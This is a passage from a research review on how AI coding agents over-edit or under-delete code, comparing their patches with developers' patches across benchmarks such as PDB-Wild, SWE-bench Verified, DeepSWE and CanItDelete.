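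The low precision reported for GPT-5.1-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking is partly due to how the researchers chose the programs. They removed 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine tested models had handled perfectly. With those programs included, GPT-5.1-Codex's precision rises from 39.7% to 50.3%. That is still the lowest of the nine, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest at 78.1%.

A second set, PDB-Wild, has 484 programs with faults that span several lines. Nearly half of them use source files from real repositories, 110 to 1,222 lines long. The results include newer models:

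| Model | Programs passing all tests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.1% | 77.8% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 60.9% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 77.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 68.6% | 37.1% | 59.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.4% | 45.7% | 62.3% |

On both benchmarks, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro edit more narrowly than GPT-5.5. But the benchmarks differ on whether narrower editing goes with a higher pass rate, since GPT-5.5 passes more often than Opus 4.7 on this one.

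These models had instructions to edit as little as possible. Without them, precision on a sample of single-line faults fell below 20% for GPT-5.1-Codex and by 40 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The instructions may also help explain why the pilot found little over-editing on simple faults, while Zhu and colleagues, whose default prompt lacked them, found a lot.

In another test on 500 programs, set up more like a coding agent, models could make up to three attempts and see the tests and error messages each time. This feedback helped them fix more faults, but in most cases their precision stayed the same or fell. Claude Code did best of the agent setups, with only about 50% precision.

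The extra edits differ somewhat in kind from those that Zhu and colleagues found. The developers inspected repairs that fixed every fault but included unnecessary edits. The model had altered code that was already correct in 66.8% of these repairs and added redundant checks in only 9.8%. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the shares from Zhu and colleagues given above cover only the most extreme repairs, and one repair could count under several types. An instruction to edit minimally may also discourage added checks more than other changes.

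### An earlier measure

Cassano, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can It Edit?*, had already tried to measure unnecessary edits. Their benchmark, CanItEdit, has 105 hand-written Python tasks, each with a detailed and a brief version of its instruction. Their measure, ExcessCode, is the share of changed lines that no test executes, averaged over edits that pass the tests.

In the price example, tests that use only non-empty lists would never execute `return 0`, so one of the three changed lines would count as excess. But if the model had rewritten the function as a ten-line loop, the tests would execute every line and ExcessCode would be zero. ExcessCode therefore counts untested code, which leaves out most unnecessary code.

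This helps explain why the scores are so low. With detailed instructions, GPT-4 scored 0.15 and GPT-3.5-Turbo 0.47. These are presumably percentages, since one small model scored 2.79 with brief instructions. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) reports 0.31 for the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro with detailed instructions, but the margins of error are too wide to show that it was worse than GPT-4. Cassano and colleagues also found that larger models tended to have less excess code, but this trend was inconsistent among the Qwen models that Zhu and colleagues tested.

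### Limits of injected faults

Passing the tests is weaker evidence than it appears, even on these small problems. *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) audited CanItEdit and a similar benchmark, EDIT-Bench. Among the EDIT-Bench tasks whose tests execute less than three-quarters of the edited lines, 59% had tests that would not detect unrelated changes elsewhere in the code. One task asks for dropout layers in a neural network, and its tests only count those layers. A model could also change the settings of other layers and still pass.

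*Precise Debugging Benchmark* checked for hidden errors by submitting 216 passing patches to LeetCode, a programming site with more extensive tests. LeetCode rejected only four. Those four had an average precision of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the others. This fits the idea that larger rewrites are riskier, but four cases are too few to be sure.

Injected faults may also be easier to find than ordinary ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models as reviewers of hardware designs. Together, they missed 9 of 504 faults made by changing a single operator, but 28 of 504 bugs that language models had introduced while writing the code. This is not direct evidence about the size of repairs, but a model that cannot locate a fault might well rewrite more of the code around it.

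*Precise Debugging Benchmark* tests whether its faults look natural by asking experienced programmers to tell them from the bugs in another benchmark, DebugBench. The programmers were right 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. However, the paper describes DebugBench as synthetic, so this shows only that two sets of artificial bugs look alike.

A little evidence comes from real bugs. Zhu and colleagues ran Qwen3 models on single-method bugs from Defects4J, a collection of bugs from Java projects. Before any special training, Qwen3-14B had an excess of 0.105, close to the 0.123 it scored on injected Python faults. But it repaired only 14.9% of the Java bugs, and those were probably the easier ones.

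Longer code seems to make over-editing worse. On the single-line faults in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, average precision fell as programs grew longer, so results from ten-line functions may understate the problem in larger files. Short functions also lack the callers and project conventions that can determine whether an extra check is redundant or necessary.

The most serious limitation of these benchmarks is that the right repair is nearly always small. A model that always changed as little as possible would do very well on them, even if it also made tiny edits when a fault needed broad ones. Tests with one-token faults don't measure whether a model would recognise when a repair has to be large, as some developer patches are.

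## Agents' patches compared with developers' patches

With a real bug, nobody knows the smallest correct fix, so researchers compare an agent's patch with the one the project's developers merged. Two large studies from 2026 made this comparison on SWE-bench Verified, using only patches that passed the benchmark's tests, and their results seem to disagree. Luo, Keung and colleagues, in *Refine After Generation*, found that a typical system's patches were more than twice as large as the developers'. Three months later, Goel and colleagues also found that agents changed more lines, but concluded that the agents' code was at least as necessary as the developers'. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

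### Patch size in 28 systems

Luo and colleagues collected 28 systems from the benchmark's public leaderboard in November 2025. The systems ranged from Trae, which resolved 376 of the 500 tasks, to SWE-agent running GPT-4o, which resolved 116. For each resolved task, the researchers divided the number of lines the system added or deleted by the number the developers added or deleted. They then averaged each system's ratios and subtracted 100%, so a system whose patches match the developers' in size scores 0% and one whose patches are twice as large scores +100%.

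All 28 systems scored above zero, with a median of +121.78%. The median system also edited 13.06% more files, and its patches added 43.99% more cyclomatic complexity (a count of the independent paths through the code) than the developers' patches. For net changes (lines added minus lines deleted), the median was +80.91%, but three systems fell below the developers.

Averaging ratios gives short fixes a lot of weight. Suppose the developers fixed one bug with 2 lines and another with 50, while an agent changed 10 lines for the first and 50 for the second. The ratios are 5 and 1, which average to 3, so the agent scores +200%. But it changed only 15% more lines in total, 60 against the developers' 52.

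The line counts also include edits that are not part of the fix. SWE-bench stores the developers' test changes separately, so an agent's patch that includes tests is compared with a developer patch that has none. Some systems also left behind scripts they had written to reproduce the bug. Luo and colleagues checked the patches by hand and found that the number of resolved patches with such auxiliary edits ranged from 0 to 320 per system. Zai's system, running GLM 4.6, had the most, with 320 of 341, and scored +15,143%. The four systems that scored above +1,000% were also the four with the largest share of resolved patches containing auxiliary edits.

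Five systems had none of these edits and still exceeded the developers, by between 17.62% (Agentless) and 97.85% (Trae), so the edits don't explain the whole difference.

### Design choices and patch size

Luo and colleagues also grouped the systems by how they work and compared the groups' average scores:

| Feature | Average total changes relative to developers |
|---|---|
| Repeated revision of a patch | with: +406.46%; without: +95.60% |
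| Leaderboard rank | top 12: +223.39%; bottom 12: +118.09% |
| Code shown to the model | fixed window: +300.34%; whole repository: +221.23%; chosen dynamically: +105.99%; organised by structure: +72.93% |
| Request for a small patch | explicit: +208.83%; none: +191.39%; implicit: +49.65% |
| Output format | Git diff: +227.31%; structured: +130.29% (difference not significant) |

Systems that revise their patches repeatedly produced much larger patches on average than systems that don't, but patch sizes in the two groups overlap heavily. The effect size (Cliff's delta) is 0.21, which means that if you picked one patch at random from each group, the chance that the revised one was larger would exceed the chance that it was smaller by only 21 percentage points.

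The figures for rank match the individual systems' scores only if the four systems above +1,000% are excluded. Even among the remaining 24, a few very large scores raise the averages. The medians are about +126% for the top 12 and +67% for the bottom 12, so higher-ranked systems still had larger patches.

Luo and colleagues describe all these results as associations. Systems that differ in one feature usually differ in others, including the underlying model, which can make a large difference. SWE-agent, for example, scored +275.87% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and +4,461.90% with SWE-agent-LM-32B.

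The result for explicit requests may hide any benefit of asking for a small patch, because developers may add the request when their system already over-edits. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* tested the same models on the same faults with and without the request, and the request made a large difference. Those programs were short, however, and the instruction may have less effect in a long agent session.

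### Necessity precision

Every line in a large patch may be necessary. To test this, Goel and colleagues divided each finished patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, then undid one block at a time and reran the benchmark's tests. Changes with at most one unchanged line between them counted as a single block, as did each new file. If a test failed, they counted the block as needed.

necessity precision = needed blocks / all blocks in the patch

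Their example is a function, `parse_date`, that should return `None` for an empty string but raises an error instead. An agent's patch fixes this and makes three other changes:

| Block | Tests after undoing it | Needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Check the type of the input | pass | no |
| Return `None` for an empty string | fail | yes |
| Rename a local variable | pass | no |
| Write a debugging message to the log | pass | no |

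The patch's necessity precision is 1/4. A score of 1 would mean that the patch is 1-minimal, the standard that delta debugging aims for.

The score depends partly on where the edits are. If the type check were directly above the fix, the two would form one needed block and the score would rise to 1/3. Half of the developer patches have only one block, and these always score 1 because undoing the block undoes the whole fix.

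Goel and colleagues graded 7,660 successful patches that 18 models wrote in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Of these, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified and 932 were for DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. They graded the developers' patches the same way, since developers also write code that the tests don't need.

### Tests and documentation

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, which is close to Luo and colleagues' result. Outside test files, the ratio was only 1.09. It was 0.86 for code alone, which also excludes documentation, comments and configuration.

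Tests made up 61% of the agents' extra edits, code 21%, documentation 13%, and comments or formatting 5%. "Extra" here covers every edit to a test file, plus any other edited block that wasn't needed to pass the benchmark's tests. The benchmark replaces the agent's version of the relevant test files before grading, so it cannot show whether the agent's own tests were useful.

Goel and colleagues inserted 1,962 small artificial bugs into the patched code for 271 tasks. The tests that agents had added caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's tests. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. Many of the agents' tests would therefore be worth keeping, although some existed only because the agents had also added unneeded code. In patches that contained both test edits and unneeded code, 37.8%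 of the test edits referred to names found only in the unneeded code.

The agents' patches also had a slightly smaller share of unneeded code than the developers' patches, with an average necessity precision of 0.887 against 0.864. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers did, four showed no significant difference, and three left more. Agents also scored higher among patches with several blocks, averaging about 0.75 against the developers' 0.729, so single-block patches don't account for the overall result.

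### Using a stricter oracle

These scores are only as reliable as the benchmark's tests. By those tests, 33% of all the code blocks in developers' own patches are unneeded, compared with about 26% for agents. (Both figures are higher than the average scores suggest, because unneeded blocks are concentrated in patches with many blocks.) Developers presumably wanted most of the blocks counted as unneeded in their patches, so the tests must be missing a lot of intended behaviour.

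Goel and colleagues therefore had GPT-6.1 Sol write short programs, called probes, that run the changed code on various inputs. The model saw neither the benchmark's tests nor the developers' patch. The researchers ran each probe on the agent's full patch, on the same patch without the block in question, and on the developers' patch. They did this for 3,559 agent code blocks that the tests had marked as unneeded:

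| Result | Share of blocks |
|---|---|
| Developers' patch behaves like the agent's full patch | 35.5% |
| Developers' patch behaves like the agent's patch without the block | 44.6% |
| Developers' patch matches neither version, or the probes disagree | 8.4% |
| Removing the block makes no difference on any probe | 11.5% |

Removing a block changed the program's behaviour in 89% of cases, for example by making it raise or suppress an error on inputs similar to those in the bug report. A reviewer therefore can't assume that this code has no effect. The blocks in the first row of the table are parts of the proper fix that the tests didn't check. Those in the second row add behaviour that the developers' version doesn't have, and they make up about a tenth of all the blocks the agents wrote.

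The stricter oracle counts a block as needed if the tests need it or if the developers' patch shares the behaviour it adds. This raises the agents' average to 0.925 and the developers' to 0.970. The agents' average was 2.3 percentage points higher than the developers' and is now 4.5 points lower. Of the 18 models, 12 leave significantly more unneeded code than the developers, and none leaves significantly less.

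This comparison favours the developers, because their patch is also the standard. Any developer block that changes behaviour on the probes counts as needed, whereas an agent's block has to match what the developers did. If an agent added sensible handling for an empty input that crashes the developers' version, that code would count against it. Goel and colleagues also tried counting any change in behaviour as needed, and the agents then scored slightly higher than the developers, at 0.978 to 0.970.

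Whether agents do worse than developers therefore depends on whether behaviour that the developers didn't add counts as excess. It usually should when the user asked for a small correction, because the user has to notice, understand and agree to even a sensible addition.

### Differences between models and tasks

The table shows some of the 18 models. All columns except the last are for SWE-bench Verified, and the scores use the benchmark's own tests.

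| Model | Tasks resolved | Code lines relative to developers | Code necessity | Difference from developers on the same tasks | Code necessity on DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.82 | 0.900 | +0.042 | 0.790 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.4% | 0.86 | 0.897 | +0.024 | 0.822 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.4% | 0.85 | 0.889 | +0.025 | 0.749 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 1.32 | 0.765 | −0.095 | 0.748 |
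| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 1.36 | 0.789 | −0.074 | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.6% | 0.86 | 0.922 | +0.052 | 0.814 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 76.4% | 0.72 | 0.929 | +0.055 | 0.821 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% | 0.74 | 0.946 | +0.059 | 0.798 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.0% | 1.15 | 0.873 | −0.003 | n/a |

Only Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash left significantly more unneeded code than the developers. These three models and Claude Haiku 4.5 were also the only ones that changed more lines of code than the developers. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 resolved nearly the same share of tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task and Sonnet 0.34.

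OpenAI's models had some of the highest excess scores on Zhu and colleagues' short functions, but they don't stand out here, and GPT-5.6 Luna has the highest necessity score. The OpenAI models here are newer and work as agents on whole projects, and either difference could explain the change. The harness seems to matter less. When Goel and colleagues compared the same models' patches from Copilot CLI and from other harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, the average necessity scores differed by at most 0.016.

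DeepSWE's tasks, by contrast, ask for new features, and its patches have about six times as many blocks. Code made up 58% of the extra edits and tests only 26%. But the developers' solutions also contained a lot of code that wasn't needed to pass the tests, and the averages were nearly equal, at 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers.

On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code (a rank correlation of −0.59 between the share solved and code necessity), but SWE-bench Verified showed no such relationship. A new feature has many details that tests don't check, so some of the code counted as unneeded on DeepSWE is probably wanted. This miscounting is worse on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark with large patches, where only about half of the developers' own code is needed to pass the tests.

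### Where the unneeded code comes from

One plausible source of unneeded code is debugging. While looking for a fault, an agent might add a check or try a change, then move on to another idea without undoing it. Before their main experiments, Goel and colleagues recorded a prediction that such leftovers would account for at least 40% of the unneeded edits.

They replayed each session one edit at a time to find the step that last changed each block. Simple rules and a language model then classified the steps by purpose. The results for code on SWE-bench Verified were:

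| Purpose of the step | Unneeded code blocks | Share of all unneeded code blocks | Share of this step's blocks that were unneeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the fix | 3,315 | 83% | 25% |
| Revise the fix | 438 | 11% | 29% |
| Try out an idea | 120 | 3% | 40% |
| Undo earlier changes | 79 | 2% | 53% |
| Reproduce the fault | 33 | 1% | 30% |

Agents wrote only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks (3.9%) during debugging steps. Code written for experiments was more likely to be unneeded than code written for the fix, but very little of the experimental code remained in the final patch. Most of the unneeded code was already in the patch when the agent's own tests first passed.

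The method may miss some leftovers, because a block that an agent wrote as an experiment counts as part of the fix if the agent later edited it as part of the fix. Even if every revision counted as debugging, the share would rise only to 14.8%. No person checked the labels, so they are less certain than the counts suggest. A second language model agreed with the first on whether a step was debugging in 89.1% of sampled cases.

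These results also cast doubt on the idea that repeated revision makes patches grow. Revisions accounted for about a tenth of all the code and 11% of the unneeded code, so code from revisions was hardly more likely to be unneeded than code from first attempts. The larger patches that Luo and colleagues found in systems that revise repeatedly may come from tests and leftover scripts, or from other differences between the systems. Their sample also included older agents, some of which did leave unneeded files behind.

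In the newer agents, most unneeded code is part of the model's proposed solution, so better cleanup during debugging would remove little of it. Goel and colleagues tested ways of trimming finished patches, and they recommend removing unneeded code from the examples used to train models.

### Why some patches are longer

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared the length of agents' and developers' patches, in characters, after removing test changes, new files and anything not written in Python. For every model tested, more than 15% of the successful patches were over 1.5 times as long as the developers'. Newer models tended to produce longer patches.

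Two language models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, then labelled the causes in every successful patch that was longer than the developers' version. A patch could have several causes.

| Cause | Approximate share of longer patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose implementation | 60% | Storing intermediate results in variables unnecessarily |
| Scope creep | 50–65% | Changing behaviour unrelated to the issue, or reformatting existing code |
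| Overly defensive code | 20–30% | Adding type checks or catching more errors |
| Excessive documentation | 20–30% | Adding comments that explain obvious code |
| Over-engineering | 10% | Creating a new class for a specific fix |

The instructions required both models to assume that the developers' patch was minimal and optimal, and to give at least one cause, so the models could not answer that the extra code was an improvement. The labels are therefore better evidence of how the patches differ than of how much code was unwanted.

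Goel and colleagues' necessity precision scores miss most verbose code, the cause at the top of the table. If an agent writes ten lines in one block where two would do, undoing the block breaks the fix, so all ten lines count as needed.

Their line counts partly make up for this and show most models changing less code than the developers. That appears to conflict with Wang and colleagues' results, but the two studies calculate their ratios differently. Goel and colleagues added up the lines across all tasks before dividing, while Wang and colleagues averaged a separate ratio for each task, which gives short fixes more weight. Both results could be right if agents' patches are longer than developers' on small fixes and shorter on large ones. The studies also used different models and harnesses.

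Agents also leave things out. The same two language models both flagged 57% of the agents' successful patches as behaving differently from the developers' patches. Around 20% lacked something the developers had included, and more than 10% contained unrelated changes. The models read the code without running it, so their judgements are weaker evidence than the probes.

### What maintainers accept

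Project maintainers, who decide what gets merged, can judge whether a patch is acceptable on grounds that tests don't cover. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 patches by agents. The maintainers work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They didn't know which patches came from agents, though they may sometimes have guessed.

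Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency. The maintainers also reviewed 47 developer patches that had actually been merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. On average, these adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below the models' scores on the automated tests.

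The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection: the patch did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or it was of poor quality, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did much worse on quality than Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in quality.

METR's published categories don't separate verbosity from other quality problems, so the number of patches rejected for doing too much is unknown. The rejections mainly concern the code itself, because METR told the maintainers to ignore the projects' testing requirements and removed stray debugging files from the patches.

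The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting might solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results don't cover most of the models that Goel and colleagues graded.

### Pull requests outside benchmarks

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 merged GitHub pull requests (patches submitted for review) from agents with 5,081 from human developers. The agents' pull requests added and deleted fewer lines and touched fewer files.

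This doesn't contradict the benchmark results. The agents and developers were doing different work, so comparing the sizes of their patches means little. Developers may give agents the smaller jobs, and a sample of merged pull requests excludes any sprawling ones that maintainers rejected.

Some evidence suggests that agents' additions don't last as long as developers'. In Pham and Ghaleb's *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), named elements of code that were later removed had lasted a median of 3 days if an agent introduced them and 34 days if a person did. Some of the agents' elements may have been unnecessary from the start. But agents may also be used more in projects where all code changes quickly, and Pham and Ghaleb take the result as a sign that agents work on narrow tasks.

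### How far the charge holds

On SWE-bench Verified, agents change more lines than the developers did, but most of the extra lines are tests and documentation, which a project may want. The evidence that agents generally over-edit code is weak. Of the 18 models, 14 changed fewer lines of code than the developers did, and 15 left no more code that could be removed with the tests still passing. The Gemini Flash models are the clear exception.

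The case is stronger against edits that change behaviour the developers left alone. These edits make up about a tenth of agents' code blocks, and they are usually part of the fix, where a reviewer can't easily separate them from the necessary changes.

OpenAI found that models had memorized some of this benchmark's developer patches, so the true figure could be higher. These measures also cover only the edits an agent made, so an agent that leaves obsolete code in place can still get a perfect necessity score.

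## Keeping old code instead of deleting or reverting it

Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, measured how often agents keep code that the developers deleted. They listed the lines that the developers removed and checked how many of them the agent removed too:

deletion recall = lines that both the developers and the agent removed / lines that the developers removed

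If the developers removed four lines and the agent removed three of them, its recall is 75%, whatever else it removed.

The researchers applied this measure to five SWE-bench Verified submissions from 2025, all using the OpenHands harness. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 and Salesforce's SAGE. The developers had removed at least one line of non-test code in 377 of the 500 tasks. To compare the models on equal terms, the researchers used only the 197 of these tasks that all five solved and the 57 that all five failed.

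On the solved tasks, average recall ranged from 65.2% for Kimi K2 to 71.7% for Opus 4.5. Patches that passed the tests therefore kept, on average, 28.3% to 34.8% of the code that developers deleted in each task. On the failed tasks, recall was between 19.8% and 30.4%.

Recall varied a lot from task to task. Every model's median on the solved tasks was 100%, so in at least half of them the agent removed everything the developers removed. The missed deletions that lowered the averages were all in the remaining tasks.

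Some of the missing deletions may be lines the developers reworded rather than obsolete code. A reworded line counts as removed because Ebrahimi and colleagues exclude a removed line only if the same text reappears nearby. If the developers corrected a condition on one line and an agent fixed the bug on another, the agent gets no credit for the line the developers changed.

Agents edited the right file for 92.5% to 94.4% of the lines that developers had removed, and the right function, class or module for 68.1% to 74.4%, but they removed only 44.6% to 51.6% of the lines themselves. (This last share is lower than the recall figures because it weights every line equally, so large deletions count for more.) For at least a fifth of the lines, the agent edited the surrounding code but left the line in place.

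### Guards in place of deletions

Suppose a program tidies up names before printing them on labels:

```python
def label(name):
    name = name.strip()
    name = name.title()
    return name
```

The call to `title()` capitalises the first letter of each word and puts the rest in lower case, so "Ronald McDonald" comes out as "Ronald Mcdonald". The names already arrive with the right capitals, so the developers delete that line. An agent might do this instead:

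```python
def label(name):
    name = name.strip()
    if "Mc" in name:
        return name
    name = name.title()
    return name
```

Both versions pass a test that uses the reported name, but the agent's version still turns "Vincent van Gogh" into "Vincent Van Gogh". Its deletion recall is 0, but its necessity precision is 1 because the test fails without the guard.

Ebrahimi and colleagues call this strategy "Guard-and-Go". They had a language model, MiniMax-M2.7, compare 2,358 of the agents' patches with the developers' patches and sort them into three groups:

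| Strategy | Share of patches | Share that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace most of the code that the developers removed | 50.8% | 85.2% |
| Keep that code and add a guard or bypass | 29.0% | 72.2% |
| Fix the issue somewhere else | 20.2% | 39.6% |

Guards also made up 29.0% of the patches that passed (494 of 1,703). This share is approximate because the sample includes tasks beyond the 377 with a deletion. At least 473 of the patches belong to tasks where, by the researchers' definition, the developers deleted nothing.

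The researchers sorted 550 of the guard patches into ten forms. In the most common form (40.2%), the guard handles the reported case and the old code still runs for every other input, as in the label example. Another 17.3% add a branch for one kind of input, 10.9% return a default value when something is missing, and 7.8% catch the error that the old code raises. Only 10 patches (1.8%) make the old code unreachable. Because the code that agents keep can usually still run, a reviewer has to work out whether it is still right for the inputs that reach it.

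Guards don't always make a patch larger. Among passing guard patches, 97.8% of GLM-4.6's were larger than the developers' versions, compared with 48.3% of GPT-5's and 33.0% of Opus 4.5's.

### Is keeping the code a mistake?

A patch that keeps the old code can be a valid repair. If customers typed some of the names on the labels in lower case, `title()` would still be useful, and deleting it, as the developers did, would be the worse fix. Developers may also delete code just to tidy up.

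Ebrahimi and colleagues accept that a mismatch with the developer patch does not prove an error. They rely partly on the same pattern recurring across models and tasks. They also ran two experiments whose scoring explicitly required deletion.

For the first, they took SWE-bench Verified tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developer patch. They picked the most important piece of deleted code in each task and dropped the tasks whose existing tests already covered it. For the rest, they wrote a check that reads the source file and fails if the code is still there. This left 34 tasks, which they gave to four newer models:

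| Model | Passed the original tests | Also passed the deletion check |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 76.5% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.8% | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.8% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.9% | 29.4% |
| All attempts | 63.2% | 41.9% |

Of the 86 attempts that passed the original tests, 29 (about a third) had kept the code. So newer models still do this, and the benchmark's tests often don't detect it. But this share can't be generalized to SWE-bench Verified as a whole, because the researchers chose tasks with many deletions and no test covering the main one.

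The experiment doesn't fully answer the objection either. The check examines only the file's text, without running the program, so it rejects a patch that keeps the code harmlessly. The issue descriptions included no requirement to remove anything. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that other repairs might keep the code and still behave correctly.

### When deletion is the whole task

The second experiment avoids this ambiguity by asking models to delete code. Its benchmark, CanItDelete, has 200 tasks in which the correct edit removes code and adds nothing. Ebrahimi and colleagues found 79,074 such file edits in popular Python and JavaScript projects and selected 200 of the most complex. In the median task, the file has 1,551 lines and the model has to remove 34, usually in four separate places.

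The model gets the complete file and a request of about eight words, which GPT-5.6 Sol drafted from the original change. A program then scores the result. The model fails if any code it was supposed to delete remains, even as a comment, or if it changes the behaviour of anything else.

Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 79.0% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 74.0%. Kimi K2 Thinking, MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored between 65% and 67%. Among the older and smaller models, GPT-5 scored 62%, GPT-4.1 36% and Qwen3-30B 18%.

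In 69.8% of all failures, the model left in some of the code it should have deleted. It added code while keeping what it should have deleted in only about a quarter of failures, so guards were not the main reason. In about another quarter, it deleted some of the required lines but missed others.

The researchers then gave five of the models increasing amounts of help. At the second level, the request also demanded complete removal and forbade guards, comments, replacement code and other workarounds. The third level added the names of the relevant functions or regions, and the fourth gave the exact lines to delete. The first four columns of figures show success rates, and the last two break down the failures at the fourth level:

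| Model | Request only | No workarounds | Regions named | Exact lines | Code still left | Code removed, but edit invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 79.8% | 82.7% | 97.7% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.5% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 87.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0% | 67.0% | 68.5% | 85.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 80.5% | 3.0% | 16.5% |
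| Qwen3-235B | 25.0% | 27.5% | 27.0% | 56.5% | 17.5% | 26.0% |

(The figures for Opus 4.8 cover 173 tasks, because some of its requests failed for technical reasons.)

The main difficulty on these tasks seems to be working out where the deletion starts and stops, since only giving the exact lines to delete helped every model. Forbidding workarounds changed success by at most 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Ebrahimi and colleagues suspect that models share the preference for additions found in people and in written English, but if that preference were the main cause of failure here, an explicit ban on additions should have helped.

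The requests may partly explain that difficulty, since eight words can't describe much about 34 lines in four places, although one of the researchers checked that each request and file together contained enough information to identify all the code. The tasks were also designed to be unusually hard, so the scores don't predict how often a model would fail at an ordinary deletion.

### Deleting too much

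When given the exact lines to remove, four of the five models almost always removed everything they should have. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed 19.5% of the tasks, mostly because it also deleted neighbouring code or changed something else. It made these invalid edits about as often with the exact lines (16.5%) as with the request alone (16.0%). Qwen3-235B made them more often with the exact lines (26.0%) than with the request alone (20.5%).

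A similar trade-off appears across OpenAI's models. Given only the request, GPT-4.1 left required code behind in 114 tasks and made an invalid edit after a complete deletion in 14. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 20 and 32. Training a small model on deletion examples had much the same effect in a pilot by the same researchers. Part of the increase in invalid edits is expected, because a model can only fail this way after removing all the required code.

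Models sometimes delete working code during ordinary repairs too. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked three models to make each of 212 small changes from eight C projects, then inspected every patch by hand. They judged that 20 patches, about 3% of the total, failed because the model deleted unrelated code. GPT-4o wrote nine of these, Ministral 3 (14 billion parameters) six and Qwen3-Coder (30 billion) five.

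In one task, the developers of packcc, a parser generator, had added support for escaped backslashes. GPT-4o deleted three unrelated cases from the same block of code, which broke the project's tests.

The count is probably too low, because each patch received only one label. For instance, when GPT-4o tried to fix an indexing error in a data-structure library, it removed three variables unrelated to the fault, but Chong and colleagues counted that patch under a different failure. The models returned the code unchanged much more often, in 88 patches. All three models are old or small by current standards, and they had only one reply and could not run tests, so a current agent might behave quite differently.

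### Deletion in everyday commits

The best-known figures on deletion outside benchmarks come from a report by Bill Harding, the chief executive of GitClear. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, since its *Code quality metrics based on 2024 breakthrough AI research* advertises GitClear's tools for measuring code quality and reviewing pull requests.

According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), GitClear and GitKraken analysed 623 million code changes made between 2023 and 2026. Changes that remove or update code untouched for more than 12 months have fallen 74% since 2023. Error masking, which includes code that catches errors without fixing their cause, has risen 47%.

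One would expect both trends if agents leave old code alone and add checks around it. But only about a quarter of commits were AI-assisted. Even if none of those touched old code, that would explain a fall of only about 25%, unless AI-assisted commits are much larger than others or many of them are unlabeled. Most of the decline probably has other causes. The measure also combines removals with updates, so it doesn't show that deletion in particular has fallen.

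### Undoing failed work

Agents can also leave unwanted code in a patch by failing to undo their own mistakes. The tracing by Goel and colleagues suggests that agents usually clean up temporary code. But it covers only successful patches, and failed runs are more likely to include a whole approach that the agent needed to abandon.

*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 914 runs on SWE-bench Verified in which the agent edited the right functions but submitted an incorrect patch. The agents used the SWE-agent harness with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or one of five Qwen3 models. In 39.7% of these runs, the agent reached the right code and then lost or abandoned its progress.

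In most of these cases (266 runs), the agent edited the right file at least three times without settling on a fix. In one Django task, GPT-5 edited the correct code twice. Its next two edits failed because the text it tried to replace was no longer there. It then gave up on that file and submitted a change to an unrelated one.

In the other 97 runs, one of the agent's edits closely resembled the developers' fix, but a later edit, typically about six steps afterwards, overwrote or spoiled it. In five of these runs, the earlier edit was identical to the developers' fix. In one of the five, a Django text field needed to skip its length check when it had no maximum length, and Qwen3-32B added the right condition. Fourteen steps later, it attempted the same fix again by replacing a larger block of text and accidentally deleted a neighbouring line that the class needed.

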